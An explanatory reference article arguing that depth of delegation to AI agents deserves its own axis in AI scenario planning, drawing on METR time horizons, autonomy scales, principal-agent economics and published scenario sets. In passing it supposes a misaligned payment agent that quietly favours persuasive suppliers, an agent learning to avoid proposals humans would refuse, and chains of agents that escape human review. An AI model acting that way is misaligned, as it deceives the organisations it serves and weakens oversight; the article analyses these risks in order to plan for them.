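# Depth of delegation to AI agents as a dimension of AI scenarios

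## Background: scenario axes and AI agents

Depth of delegation is how much real decision-making authority people have given AI agents over a particular function, and how hard that authority would be to take back. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Scenario planners describe several possible futures so that governments and firms can test their plans against each one. They usually sort AI futures by how capable the technology becomes. Depth of delegation could be a separate way to sort them.

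Two worlds in 2030 could have identical AI models but delegate different decisions to agents. In the first world, agents prepare a hospital's supplier payments and an accounts clerk releases them. Agents draft rulings on disability claims, and a benefits officer signs each ruling or sends it back. Agents also rank possible military targets, and an officer picks one or none. In the second world, agents pay the suppliers, rule on the claims and select the targets. The people who used to do those jobs either read a report at the end of the week or no longer work there.

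Both worlds fall at the same point on a capability axis, which runs from weak AI to strong AI. A planner who uses only that axis will write a single scenario for both and will assume, probably without noticing, who makes the decisions.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives a date or a probability for an event, and it can turn out to be wrong. A scenario describes one way the future could go, in enough detail to assess how a particular policy would fare. Its writers claim only that it is plausible. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five AI futures and gives no likelihoods for them.

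Planners use scenarios partly because forecasts of AI have a poor record. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Another analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts was more favourable. In a later tournament on existential risk, AI experts and practised forecasters debated for months, but their estimates did not converge. Forecast dates also change considerably from year to year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large expert survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put it at 2060.

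Forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend using them to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Scenarios can also guide forecasting. If a plan works in some scenarios and fails in others, the planner learns which probability is worth estimating.

A weakness of scenarios is that they are hard to refute. A set of five futures is not wrong just because a sixth one happens. The set should be judged by whether it includes the futures that would call for different plans, which depends on the axes the planners used to build it.

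### Choosing axes and combining them

A scenario axis is an uncertainty with two or more defined outcomes. Planners use axes to tell imagined futures apart, and look for them among critical uncertainties, which are factors that both matter to the outcome and are hard to predict. Population ageing between now and 2030 matters a great deal to a country's welfare budget, but demographers can predict it fairly well, so it belongs in every scenario as background. It is hard to predict which company's chatbot will have the most users in 2030, but the answer makes little difference to most policies, so it would usually be a poor axis too.

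A good axis must also be able to vary independently of the others. Suppose a planner has one axis for the amount of computing that AI companies buy and proposes another for the electricity their data centres use. The amount of computing almost completely determines the electricity use, so the second axis adds no new futures and is worthless. A looser connection does less harm. If two factors only tend to rise together, some combinations are unlikely, but those may be the ones a planner should prepare for.

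The simplest way to combine axes is a two-by-two grid, made by choosing two extreme outcomes for each of two axes and writing a scenario for each of the four cells. The outcomes don't have to be extreme, and an axis can have more than two. Convergence Analysis builds a nine-cell example from two published sets of scenarios. One axis is the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Its outcomes are about five years, about twenty years, and business as usual. The other axis is how hard it is to make AI safe, for which the AI company Anthropic has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases.

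The grid is useful because the best choice on one axis can depend on the other. Considered alone, a twenty-year wait for general AI may look better than a five-year one because it leaves more time to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, the technology may do more good than harm, so sooner could be better. A planner who assessed each axis separately would miss this reversal. On a grid of capability against delegation, the two worlds of 2030 fall in the same column but in different rows.

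The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as axes are added. Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, and Convergence Analysis estimates that around four to six axes is the most people can reason through directly. It describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield whose variables allowed 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield kept the work manageable by assessing the law against mostly one variable at a time, but this left out interactions between the variables.

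Morphological analysis is the usual remedy. The planner lists the possible outcomes of every factor, compares each outcome with each outcome of the other factors, and rules out every combination containing a pair that cannot coexist. Working with pairs saves effort because, with five two-outcome axes, there are 40 cross-axis pairs to judge and ruling out just one eliminates eight of the 32 combinations. For its original set in 2023, the Government Office for Science started with 32 such combinations, cut them to 13 with this method and a mapping of impacts, and had experts vote for the final five. In a study that Convergence Analysis reviews, Kilian and colleagues reduced 15,116,544 combinations of 14 factors to four scenarios.

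Removing so many combinations makes the final scenarios depend heavily on judgements about which outcomes can coexist. Kilian and colleagues based their judgements on a survey of expert forecasts, and Convergence Analysis notes that the resulting scenarios have predictive value only to the extent that the forecasts do. Scenarios that include delegation also depend on such judgements. A planner who assumes that people will hand authority to any AI able to use it will exclude the pair "high capability, little delegation" at the start. If every axis has two outcomes, this removes a quarter of all combinations.

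### What an agent is, and how METR measures what it can do

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools and runs a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as to search a supplier's invoices, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to write its next instruction, and the loop repeats until the task is done or time runs out. The agent's tools determine what it can affect. For example, an agent that can read a company's accounts can prepare a payment, but it needs the bank credentials to make one.

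Capability level means what AI systems can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone lets them do it. The best-known measure for agents is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent.

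The measurement starts with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* the agent's chance of success, the curve has the form

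p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here *a* sets the agent's odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* sets how steeply those odds fall as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the exponent is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is t = e^(a/b). The 80 per cent horizon corresponds to odds of four to one, so it is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b).

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR explicitly says that it does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another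 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The current horizon comes from METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2024 the horizon was about four minutes.

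Even METR's own staff have found it hard to predict how fast the horizon will grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that this guess already felt much too conservative. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A working week is around 40 hours, but the comparison is loose because METR had added longer tasks to its suite by November.

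An interval that wide is reason to be cautious about the exact number, but the trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from three minutes to thirty is also much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Scenario planners can tolerate these limitations because an axis needs only a few well-separated levels.

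The gap between tests and ordinary work is a bigger problem. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal puts at about nine minutes.

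A fair comparison of delegation "at the same capability" is between people who have the same model and the same kind of work to give it. A firm might have a model with a time horizon of a week but let it work unsupervised only on tasks that would take a person ten minutes or less. The firm may be cautious, or it may have learned that the model is reliable only up to about that length on the firm's own messy work. In the second case, the firm is delegating as much as the capability allows, and the week-long figure overstates what the model can do there.

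Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets for forecasters. The experts in their survey evidently saw a difference between capability and deployment. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Deployment is broader than delegation, since a firm can give every employee an AI system without letting it make any decisions.

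### The argument in four premises

The case for a separate axis has four premises:

1. Delegation is distinct from capability. What an AI system can do and what people have authorised it to decide are different facts.
2. Delegation varies when capability is held fixed. Comparable organisations with equally capable systems, and comparable work for them, hand over different amounts of authority.
3. The variation changes outcomes. Two futures with the same capability and different delegation differ in ways that a government or a firm would plan for differently.
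4. The usual axes hide the variation. Scenario sets built on capability, adoption, safety and geopolitics either leave delegation out or fold it into something else.

If all four hold, a planner who leaves delegation off the list of axes will miss futures that deserve a plan.

Hardly anyone will deny that delegation is distinct from capability, but that alone does not justify a separate axis. A data centre's computing and its electricity use are also distinct, yet they do not deserve an axis each. The argument depends mostly on the more contentious claim about variation. That claim would fail if competition pushed everyone to delegate as much as their systems could handle, because capability would then determine delegation after a short delay. The variation also has to be unpredictable to planners. If hospitals always delegated little and trading firms always delegated a lot, delegation would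 vary widely but would not be an uncertainty.

The premise about outcomes holds only if the differences are big enough to change a plan. A slower or more expensive version of the same future would not count. The premise about the usual axes concerns what planners have published. An adoption axis might already cover depth of delegation if it records how much authority AI has as well as how many people use it.

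## What depth of delegation means

Depth of delegation has four parts, and a change in any of them can make a delegation deeper or shallower. A hospital that lets an agent pay its suppliers, for example, settles all four at once, perhaps without much thought: which payments the agent makes, how often a person checks them, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the accounts department could take the work back.

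### The four parts

The boundaries of a delegation are the easiest part to write down. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable digital identities, describes a user called Alice who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. This permission doesn't specify whether the agent should ask Alice about every trade or can trade without ever contacting her.

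Depth of delegation is separate from how often a person checks on the agent, since someone can watch an agent constantly and still leave every choice to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the autonomy an agent receives from how it is monitored, which can be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events.

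Stakes include the size of a possible mistake and whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives the usual practical advice that teams can delegate routine, reversible actions broadly, while costly or irreversible actions may need stronger authorisation.

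Reversibility here means whether people could resume the whole function in time and at acceptable cost. A hospital may be able to recover a mistaken payment within a week even though nobody on its staff still knows how to run payments. An army cannot call back a missile, but its officers may be able to resume choosing targets the next morning. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, requires that people can take back any delegated task "without friction or stigma". The worry is that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to increase delegation without later reducing it. If reducing it looks like admitting a failure, managers will probably avoid it.

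### Capability, breadth, jobs and alignment

Depth is easy to confuse with four neighbouring quantities, and they do often move together. One example is enough to separate it from each.

Depth of delegation can differ even when capability is the same. For example, two law firms might buy the same model, but one lets it file documents with the court while the other only lets it suggest edits.

Breadth of use is the share of people, firms or decisions that AI reaches. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites OECD figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. These figures measure breadth, and they would be the same if all of those firms used AI only to edit emails. A single agent that switches a region's power lines on and off would have a great deal of authority despite its very limited breadth of use.

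Depth of delegation is different from labour displacement, which is the loss of jobs to machines. Ride-hailing companies, for example, already use software to allocate trips and set performance targets. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as handing managerial functions to a system that directs human workers. The drivers still have their jobs, but the authority to tell them what to do has moved to the software.

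Alignment, or how well a system's goals match those of the people it works for, affects whether an agent will do damage. If the agent is misaligned, the depth of delegation affects how much damage it can do. Depth and alignment can vary separately. A hospital might have a perfectly faithful agent and still require a clerk to release each payment because its auditors insist on it. Another might give its bank credentials to an agent that quietly favours whichever supplier writes the most persuasive invoices.

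### Autonomy as a design decision

The fullest argument for separating authority from capability comes from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the role left for the user. To show that capability need not change, they keep the model, the tools and the setting constant and give the agent the same job at every level, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

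- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a document on request and completes lines of code.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views along the way. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but cannot take over directly.
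- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential. It picks a format for the report and asks for a yes or no.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, doing sums that nobody looks at. A far more powerful agent with a web browser and a code editor has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step.

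This argument is convincing about what developers can build. Worked examples can't settle the empirical question of whether hospitals and banks with the same model actually choose different levels.

The essay's approach to measurement is weaker. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then adding a little more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because it can't do the task or because it can but has instructions to stop and ask. Both agents would get the same grade, so the test partly mixes up the two properties that the essay set out to separate.

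A larger difficulty for scenario planning is that the "user" in the essay can be a person or another AI. If a chatbot asks a specialist medical agent a question, the chatbot is that agent's user. The medical agent could therefore score low on autonomy because it defers to its user at every step, even though no human is involved in the decision. The levels also describe only how one agent works on one task, and do not cover what happens to an organisation's own ability to do the task.

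### Does capability unlock autonomy?

Two years earlier, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, had also treated capability and autonomy as separate scales. Their paper, from Google DeepMind, is best known for rating AI systems by performance and generality. It adds six levels of autonomy, in which AI is absent, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or a fully autonomous agent. (The names can mislead anyone comparing the two schemes. The consultant here is the AI, whereas in the Knight essay it is the human.)

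Morris and colleagues tie the two scales together more closely. They say that higher capability "unlocks" higher autonomy without determining it, and they list the capability at which each level of autonomy becomes possible or likely. AI as a consultant becomes likely with an expert-level system in a narrow field, or with the weakest grade of general AI. Full autonomy becomes likely only with general AI at one of the top two grades. Even then, people may prefer less autonomy. For example, a driving examiner will still want the candidate to steer when cars can drive themselves anywhere.

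Morris and colleagues use "unlock" for the point at which people could successfully deploy and adopt a way of working. It marks the most delegation that is likely to go well, but an organisation can delegate less for as long as it likes, or delegate more. A council could let a mediocre model rule on housing claims, for example, though the rulings would be worse. Feng and colleagues make the related point that a not very capable agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined.

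The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both allow for capable AI with little authority and for moderately capable AI with wide authority, though the second combination would often be a mistake under Morris and colleagues' scheme. A planner who read "unlocked by" as "impossible without" would wrongly remove that combination from the grid.

Critics of the paper have mostly not disputed its separation of capability from autonomy. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to how Morris and colleagues draw the capability scale, because it treats generality as a choice between narrow and general, where they think five degrees would be better.

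### Older scales of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which deals with remotely operated underwater vehicles, lists ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The middle levels distinguish a machine that acts on approval, one that acts unless someone objects in time, and one that acts and then informs its operator.

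*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an agent that ranks bids for a contract may do all the gathering and analysis but none of the choosing, so its depth of delegation is hard to place on a single ten-point scale.

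Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the single list because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes. A surgical robot and an airbag are both highly automated, but the robot gives the surgeon finer control over each incision, while the airbag leaves no time for control. A mousetrap and a land mine have little of either. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan as surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

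Depth of delegation corresponds to Shneiderman's axis of human control. A surgical robot is far more sophisticated than an airbag, but a surgeon gives up much less control to the robot than a driver gives up to the airbag.

### Formal and real authority

All these scales describe the arrangement a designer intended, but an office may work quite differently. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A company's shareholders have formal authority over its board, yet the board may follow the chief executive, who often approves whatever the divisions propose.

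Their model has a superior and a subordinate. (Economists call the subordinate an "agent", which would be confusing here.) They face at least three possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The superior's favourite is worth *B* to her. The subordinate may prefer a different project because it suits his career or saves him effort. On average, his favourite is worth α*B* to her, where α is between zero and one and measures how far their interests agree.

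Suppose the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *p*, and the subordinate with probability *q*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows, he recommends his favourite, and she has to decide what to do about it. She could refuse and get nothing. She could pick another project blindly, which is worse. Or she could accept, which is worth α*B* on average. She accepts. Her expected payoff is

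*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B* − the cost of her investigation

The subordinate's proposal goes through with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and in those cases he has the real authority although she keeps all the formal authority. Suppose the superior is informed 10 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.1) and the subordinate 90 per cent (*q* = 0.9). She then makes the choice in 10 per cent of cases, he makes it in 81 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 9 per cent. Given how little she knows, her best policy is to approve his proposals without checking them.

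The model also puts a value on the right to overrule. If she signs that right away, his choice prevails whenever he is informed, and her payoff before costs becomes *q*α*B* + (1 − *q*)*pB*. With *p* and *q* unchanged, the difference between the two arrangements is

*pq*(1 − α)*B*

Formal authority makes a difference only when the superior and the subordinate are both informed and disagree. With the same invented numbers and α at 0.8, that authority is worth 0.018*B* to the superior, or less than 2 per cent of what the best project would bring her. A superior who knows very little about the options loses almost nothing by giving up her veto, because she could rarely have used it.

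The superior chooses how much to investigate, which makes it hard to treat depth and capability as independent in this model. The benefit of a little more investigation is (1 − α*q*)*B*. With α at 0.8, an improvement in the subordinate's knowledge from *q* = 0.5 to *q* = 0.9 cuts that benefit from 0.6*B* to 0.28*B*, so she will check less. If the subordinate is an AI agent, a more capable model can thus gain more real authority while the rules, job titles and approval button stay the same. Better alignment (a higher α) has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce checking, since both leave the superior less time to investigate.

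Not all of the model applies to AI. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its managers have slightly too many people to supervise, because a boss with no time to interfere encourages subordinates to show initiative. An AI agent doesn't need that encouragement, so this reason for light supervision doesn't apply, though the money supervision costs is still a reason to limit it.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to an employer with both a human employee and an AI. Their AI finds the employer's best option with a fixed probability, while the human has to work to learn anything. The more reliable the AI is, the less the human's effort is worth, so the human puts in less effort, and the least when the AI has the final say. This effect, which they call falling "asleep at the wheel", can be severe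 enough that the employer would prefer a less reliable AI. In one version of their example, where the employee and the employer want exactly the same thing, improving the AI makes the employer worse off until the AI finds the best option half the time.

### An official and a ranked list

For example, an official who awards grants to small businesses may have an agent that reads 400 applications, scores them and puts the best twenty at the top, with a summary of each. The official has an afternoon to approve the list, and she has full formal authority to strike out any name and add any other.

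She can spend the afternoon reading the top twenty applications, and she may well catch a fraudulent one. But she is very unlikely to catch a mistaken omission, such as an excellent application that the agent ranked 312th, because she would have to read the other 380 to find it. In the terms of the 2000 model of automation, the agent has taken over the gathering and analysis, and with them most of the choosing.

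The World Economic Forum article describes a recruiter with a shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score in the same position. Their signatures identify who is accountable, but much of the choosing happened before they signed. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats such an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, can ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or pass it upwards. The grants official has formal power to override or pass upwards, but does not meet the first condition for 380 applications.

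Office rules can widen the gap. If she must write a page of justification each time she departs from the ranking, but nothing when she accepts it, she will usually accept it. The agent can then in effect award the grants without anyone at the ministry having decided that it should. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs, even though the machine does not hold authority as a human office-holder does.

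### A five-step scale

Scenario planners need something simpler than a model with two probabilities and a congruence parameter. The five-level scale below uses the hospital's supplier payments as an example. The scale and its figures are illustrations created for this reference, not an established standard or measurements.

| Level | What the agent does | Supplier payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advises | The agent recommends which invoices to pay, and a clerk makes the payments. |
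| 1 | Acts after approval | The agent prepares each payment and sends it when a clerk agrees. |
| 2 | Acts unless vetoed | The agent lists the day's payments at noon and sends them at five unless a clerk objects. |
| 3 | Acts and reports | The agent pays at once, and a clerk reads a list on Friday. |
| 4 | Acts with no practical way to take the function back | The agent pays at once, and the hospital no longer has the staff, records or software to pay anyone itself. |

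A level applies to a function, such as paying suppliers, and never to a model or a whole organisation. It should reflect real authority, so even if a job description says that a clerk approves each payment, the level depends on what the clerk can and does do.

People often describe a human's role in oversight as in the loop (approving each action), on the loop (watching and able to intervene) or out of the loop (doing neither). The human is in the loop at level 1 and on the loop at level 2. At level 3, the human is on the loop if someone reads the reports soon enough to act on them, and out of the loop otherwise. At level 4, the human is out of the loop and cannot easily resume oversight.

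Aghion and Tirole's "contingent delegation" closely resembles levels 2 and 3. The subordinate starts a project without asking, and the superior can stop it later, but at some loss. She does so only if letting it continue would cause a greater loss. Delegation reaches level 4 when taking back a whole function would cause a greater loss than any that people are likely to face from leaving it delegated. The time needed to take it back also matters. A grid operator that needs six months to retrain its engineers cannot take back a function whose failure would cause a blackout in minutes.

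An agent at the Knight essay's top level can be at level 3 rather than level 4. The human observer has an off-switch, and a person who switches off an agent that writes research reports can still write one without it. The same agent design would be at level 4 only in an organisation that could no longer manage without it.

One weakness of the scale is that levels 0 to 3 concern only how often and when a human checks, while level 4 also covers reversibility. A function can be closely checked and still be hard to take back from the agent. For example, a hospital clerk might carefully examine every payment even though nobody there could prepare one by hand. She can refuse any single payment, but she can't do without the agent. The hospital is at level 1 for checking and has one of the features of level 4, and a planner should record both facts rather than choose a number in between. The scale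 is still useful because most functions fit on it.

### Why an average misleads

Once levels have numbers, someone will want to average them. Suppose two government agencies each make 1,000 decisions a month. The first has 800 decisions at level 1, where its agent acts after approval, and the other 200 at level 0. The second has 200 decisions at level 4 and 800 at level 0. The averages are

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

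0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8

In the first agency, a person approves everything the agent does, so the agency can withhold approval if the agent begins to make systematic errors, and the staff could go back to the old procedure without much trouble. The second agency has lost practical control of a fifth of its decisions, the 200 at level 4, and has no workable response if its agent begins to make systematic errors in them.

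The levels are in order, but averaging them is unsound because nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 0 to 1. The top level could just as legitimately be called 10, which would raise the second agency's average to 2.0 and leave the first agency's at 0.8. Comparing the averages therefore measures little, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered.

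A better measure is the share of decisions at or above each level. The first agency has no decisions at level 3 or above, while the second has 20 per cent of its decisions there. The stakes should appear next to the share, because 200 decisions out of 1,000 might cover 2 per cent of an agency's budget or 90 per cent. The same caution applies to whole countries. "Moderate" national delegation in a scenario could mean that agents are widely used under supervision, or that they are used cautiously everywhere except in the payment system, which nobody can now run without them.

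### Hard cases

Human approval can be a rubber stamp. In a working day of seven and a half hours, a benefits officer signs 300 rulings drafted by an agent, which leaves 90 seconds for each. If a file takes twenty minutes to read properly, she can read about 22 of them. The function is at level 1 on paper, but in practice the agent rules on the claims and she inspects about 7 per cent of the rulings, so level 3 with spot checks is a more accurate score.

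The number of times she overrules the agent is an ambiguous measure of this, because a low count may only mean that the agent is very good. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates who expect a refusal stop proposing the project, which would also lower the count. An agent trained on past approvals could learn to do something similar. A more direct test is to slip some wrong rulings into the pile and see how many she stops. If most of them get through, her approval is not a real check on the agent. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about their approver level, noting that when approval takes only a simple click, an agent that needs it can be about as risky as one that doesn't.

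Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cut the cost of supplies. That agent engages a second agent to negotiate, which engages a third to make payments. Tomašev and colleagues call this recursive delegation. The payments agent asks the negotiating agent for approval each time, so it appears from its logs to be at level 1, but no person sees those requests. This scale counts only human checks, so the payments are at level 3 or higher.

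Limits on spending can fail in the same way. If the hospital caps its agent's spending at $50,000, and the agent passes the same cap to each of ten others, the group can spend $500,000 unless they all draw on one shared limit. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about small misunderstandings. Each agent in a chain will carry out a range of instructions without question, so a slightly wrong instruction at the top can pass through many agents. Having a human as the last link doesn't help either. A courier who delivers whatever the agent orders, to whatever address it gives, has no more say over the purchase than the payment software does.

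Suppose a benefits computer follows a simple rule that stops a claimant's payments when her recorded income passes a threshold, and no clerk can restore them. The computer has almost no capability, yet the table's wording seems to put its function at level 4. The wording also seems to put Shneiderman's land mine there, since nobody can override it once someone has stepped on it.

A fixed rule is not an AI agent, though, and it has no discretion. The legislators who chose the threshold made the decision in advance, and they can change it. The claimant has lost the chance to appeal to someone with judgement. The rule therefore stays just off the scale. Suppose the ministry replaces the threshold with a crude model that guesses whether a claimant's income is "likely to be sustained", and still gives the clerks no override. The model is now making a judgement that no legislator made. If the ministry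 also no longer employs anyone who could assess claims by hand, the function is at level 4, even though the model would do badly on any test of capability.

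## How published AI scenarios handle delegation

Most published AI scenarios mention that the authority given to AI can vary, but they usually treat it as a result of something else, most often capability. This makes a ministry that decides benefit claims with a crude income model hard to place. Its AI is weak, so a planner would look for it in the mildest scenario, where progress stalls and little changes. But a claimant there has lost more to AI than a claimant in a country with far more advanced AI, where benefits officers still read the files.

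### Capability alone

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI in each future on nine scales of ability, from language to physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. The scores are unchanged in 2030 if progress stalls, but if it accelerates, seven rise to 5, and those for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 4.

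The scenario descriptions cover how much AI depends on people, though none of the scales covers authority. If progress stalls, people still have to write detailed prompts, supply context and review the results. If it slows, they set well-defined tasks and review the important decisions. If it continues, they give only general directions and limits. If it accelerates, AI works towards broad strategic goals by itself and revises them when circumstances change.

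If these futures were workplaces, they would range from about level 0 or 1 to level 3 on the five-step scale. The paper describes only how much human involvement AI needs, so it pairs each level of capability with a single amount. But people may insist on more involvement than AI needs, as a hospital's auditors might.

Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption and declining public acceptance, and that stalled progress could coincide with high investment and broad acceptance, but they give each possibility only a sentence. The paper also includes eight variants of its main scenarios, such as AI with a poor memory and AI that is of little use outside a computer. All eight change what AI can do while leaving what people let it do the same.

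According to a summary by the OECD (2025), several members of its expert group on AI futures objected at a March 2025 meeting that the planned scenarios followed a largely linear progression of rising capability. They wanted to include variables such as adoption, governance and the reliability of AI systems. Others doubted that anyone could draw policy lessons without considering where and how people would deploy the technology. Some experts replied that AI scenarios need a limited scope to be rigorous and comparable. The proposed compromise was to address technical capability first and deployment later.

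The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted also suggested that frontier capability may be easier to predict than deployment. That is a good reason to start a forecast with capability, but it doesn't justify leaving deployment out of a scenario set, because planners look for axes among the factors that are hard to predict. If deployment is harder to predict than capability, it is at least as suitable for an axis. Capability is still a strong candidate, because the experts had little confidence in their predictions about it.

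A set of scenarios with only one axis can also go out of date quickly. In the stalled future, AI in 2030 has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person four hours. METR's estimate of that task length had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. On software tasks at least, AI had already passed the lowest future in the set, and there was no second axis to provide others.

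### Uptake as a consequence

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios organised by two variables: speed (whether AI-automated research leads quickly to fully autonomous general agents or progress levels off into narrower tools) and concentration (whether one dominant developer or several competing ones control advanced AI). Each scenario has two endings.

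These two variables summarise a longer list. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which allows 512 combinations. It then discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest.

Two of the nine factors measure capability, though they sound like measures of delegation. "Economically useful agents" exist once AI can reliably carry out well-defined office tasks of more than five steps. Automated AI research counts as achieved once agents could triple the speed of that research, even if no company deploys them to do it.

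The centre's closest factor to delegation was "quick AI uptake", which it defined as more than a billion people using AI every week. It dropped this factor as "downstream", because uptake seemed to depend heavily on capability, the mix of developers, the state of alignment and the degree of competition. It dropped job losses for a similar reason.

The centre was right to test for independence, because a factor that the others determine, such as the electricity use of data centres, adds no new futures. But it applied the test to how widely AI is used, not to how much users delegate. A billion weekly users might let AI decide almost everything or almost nothing, and no factor on the centre's published list distinguishes these cases. Its reasoning also doesn't show that the nine factors fully determine uptake. Two countries could have the same models, developers, alignment methods and competitive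 pressure but different laws on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If such laws greatly affect how much people delegate, the nine factors don't fully determine delegation.

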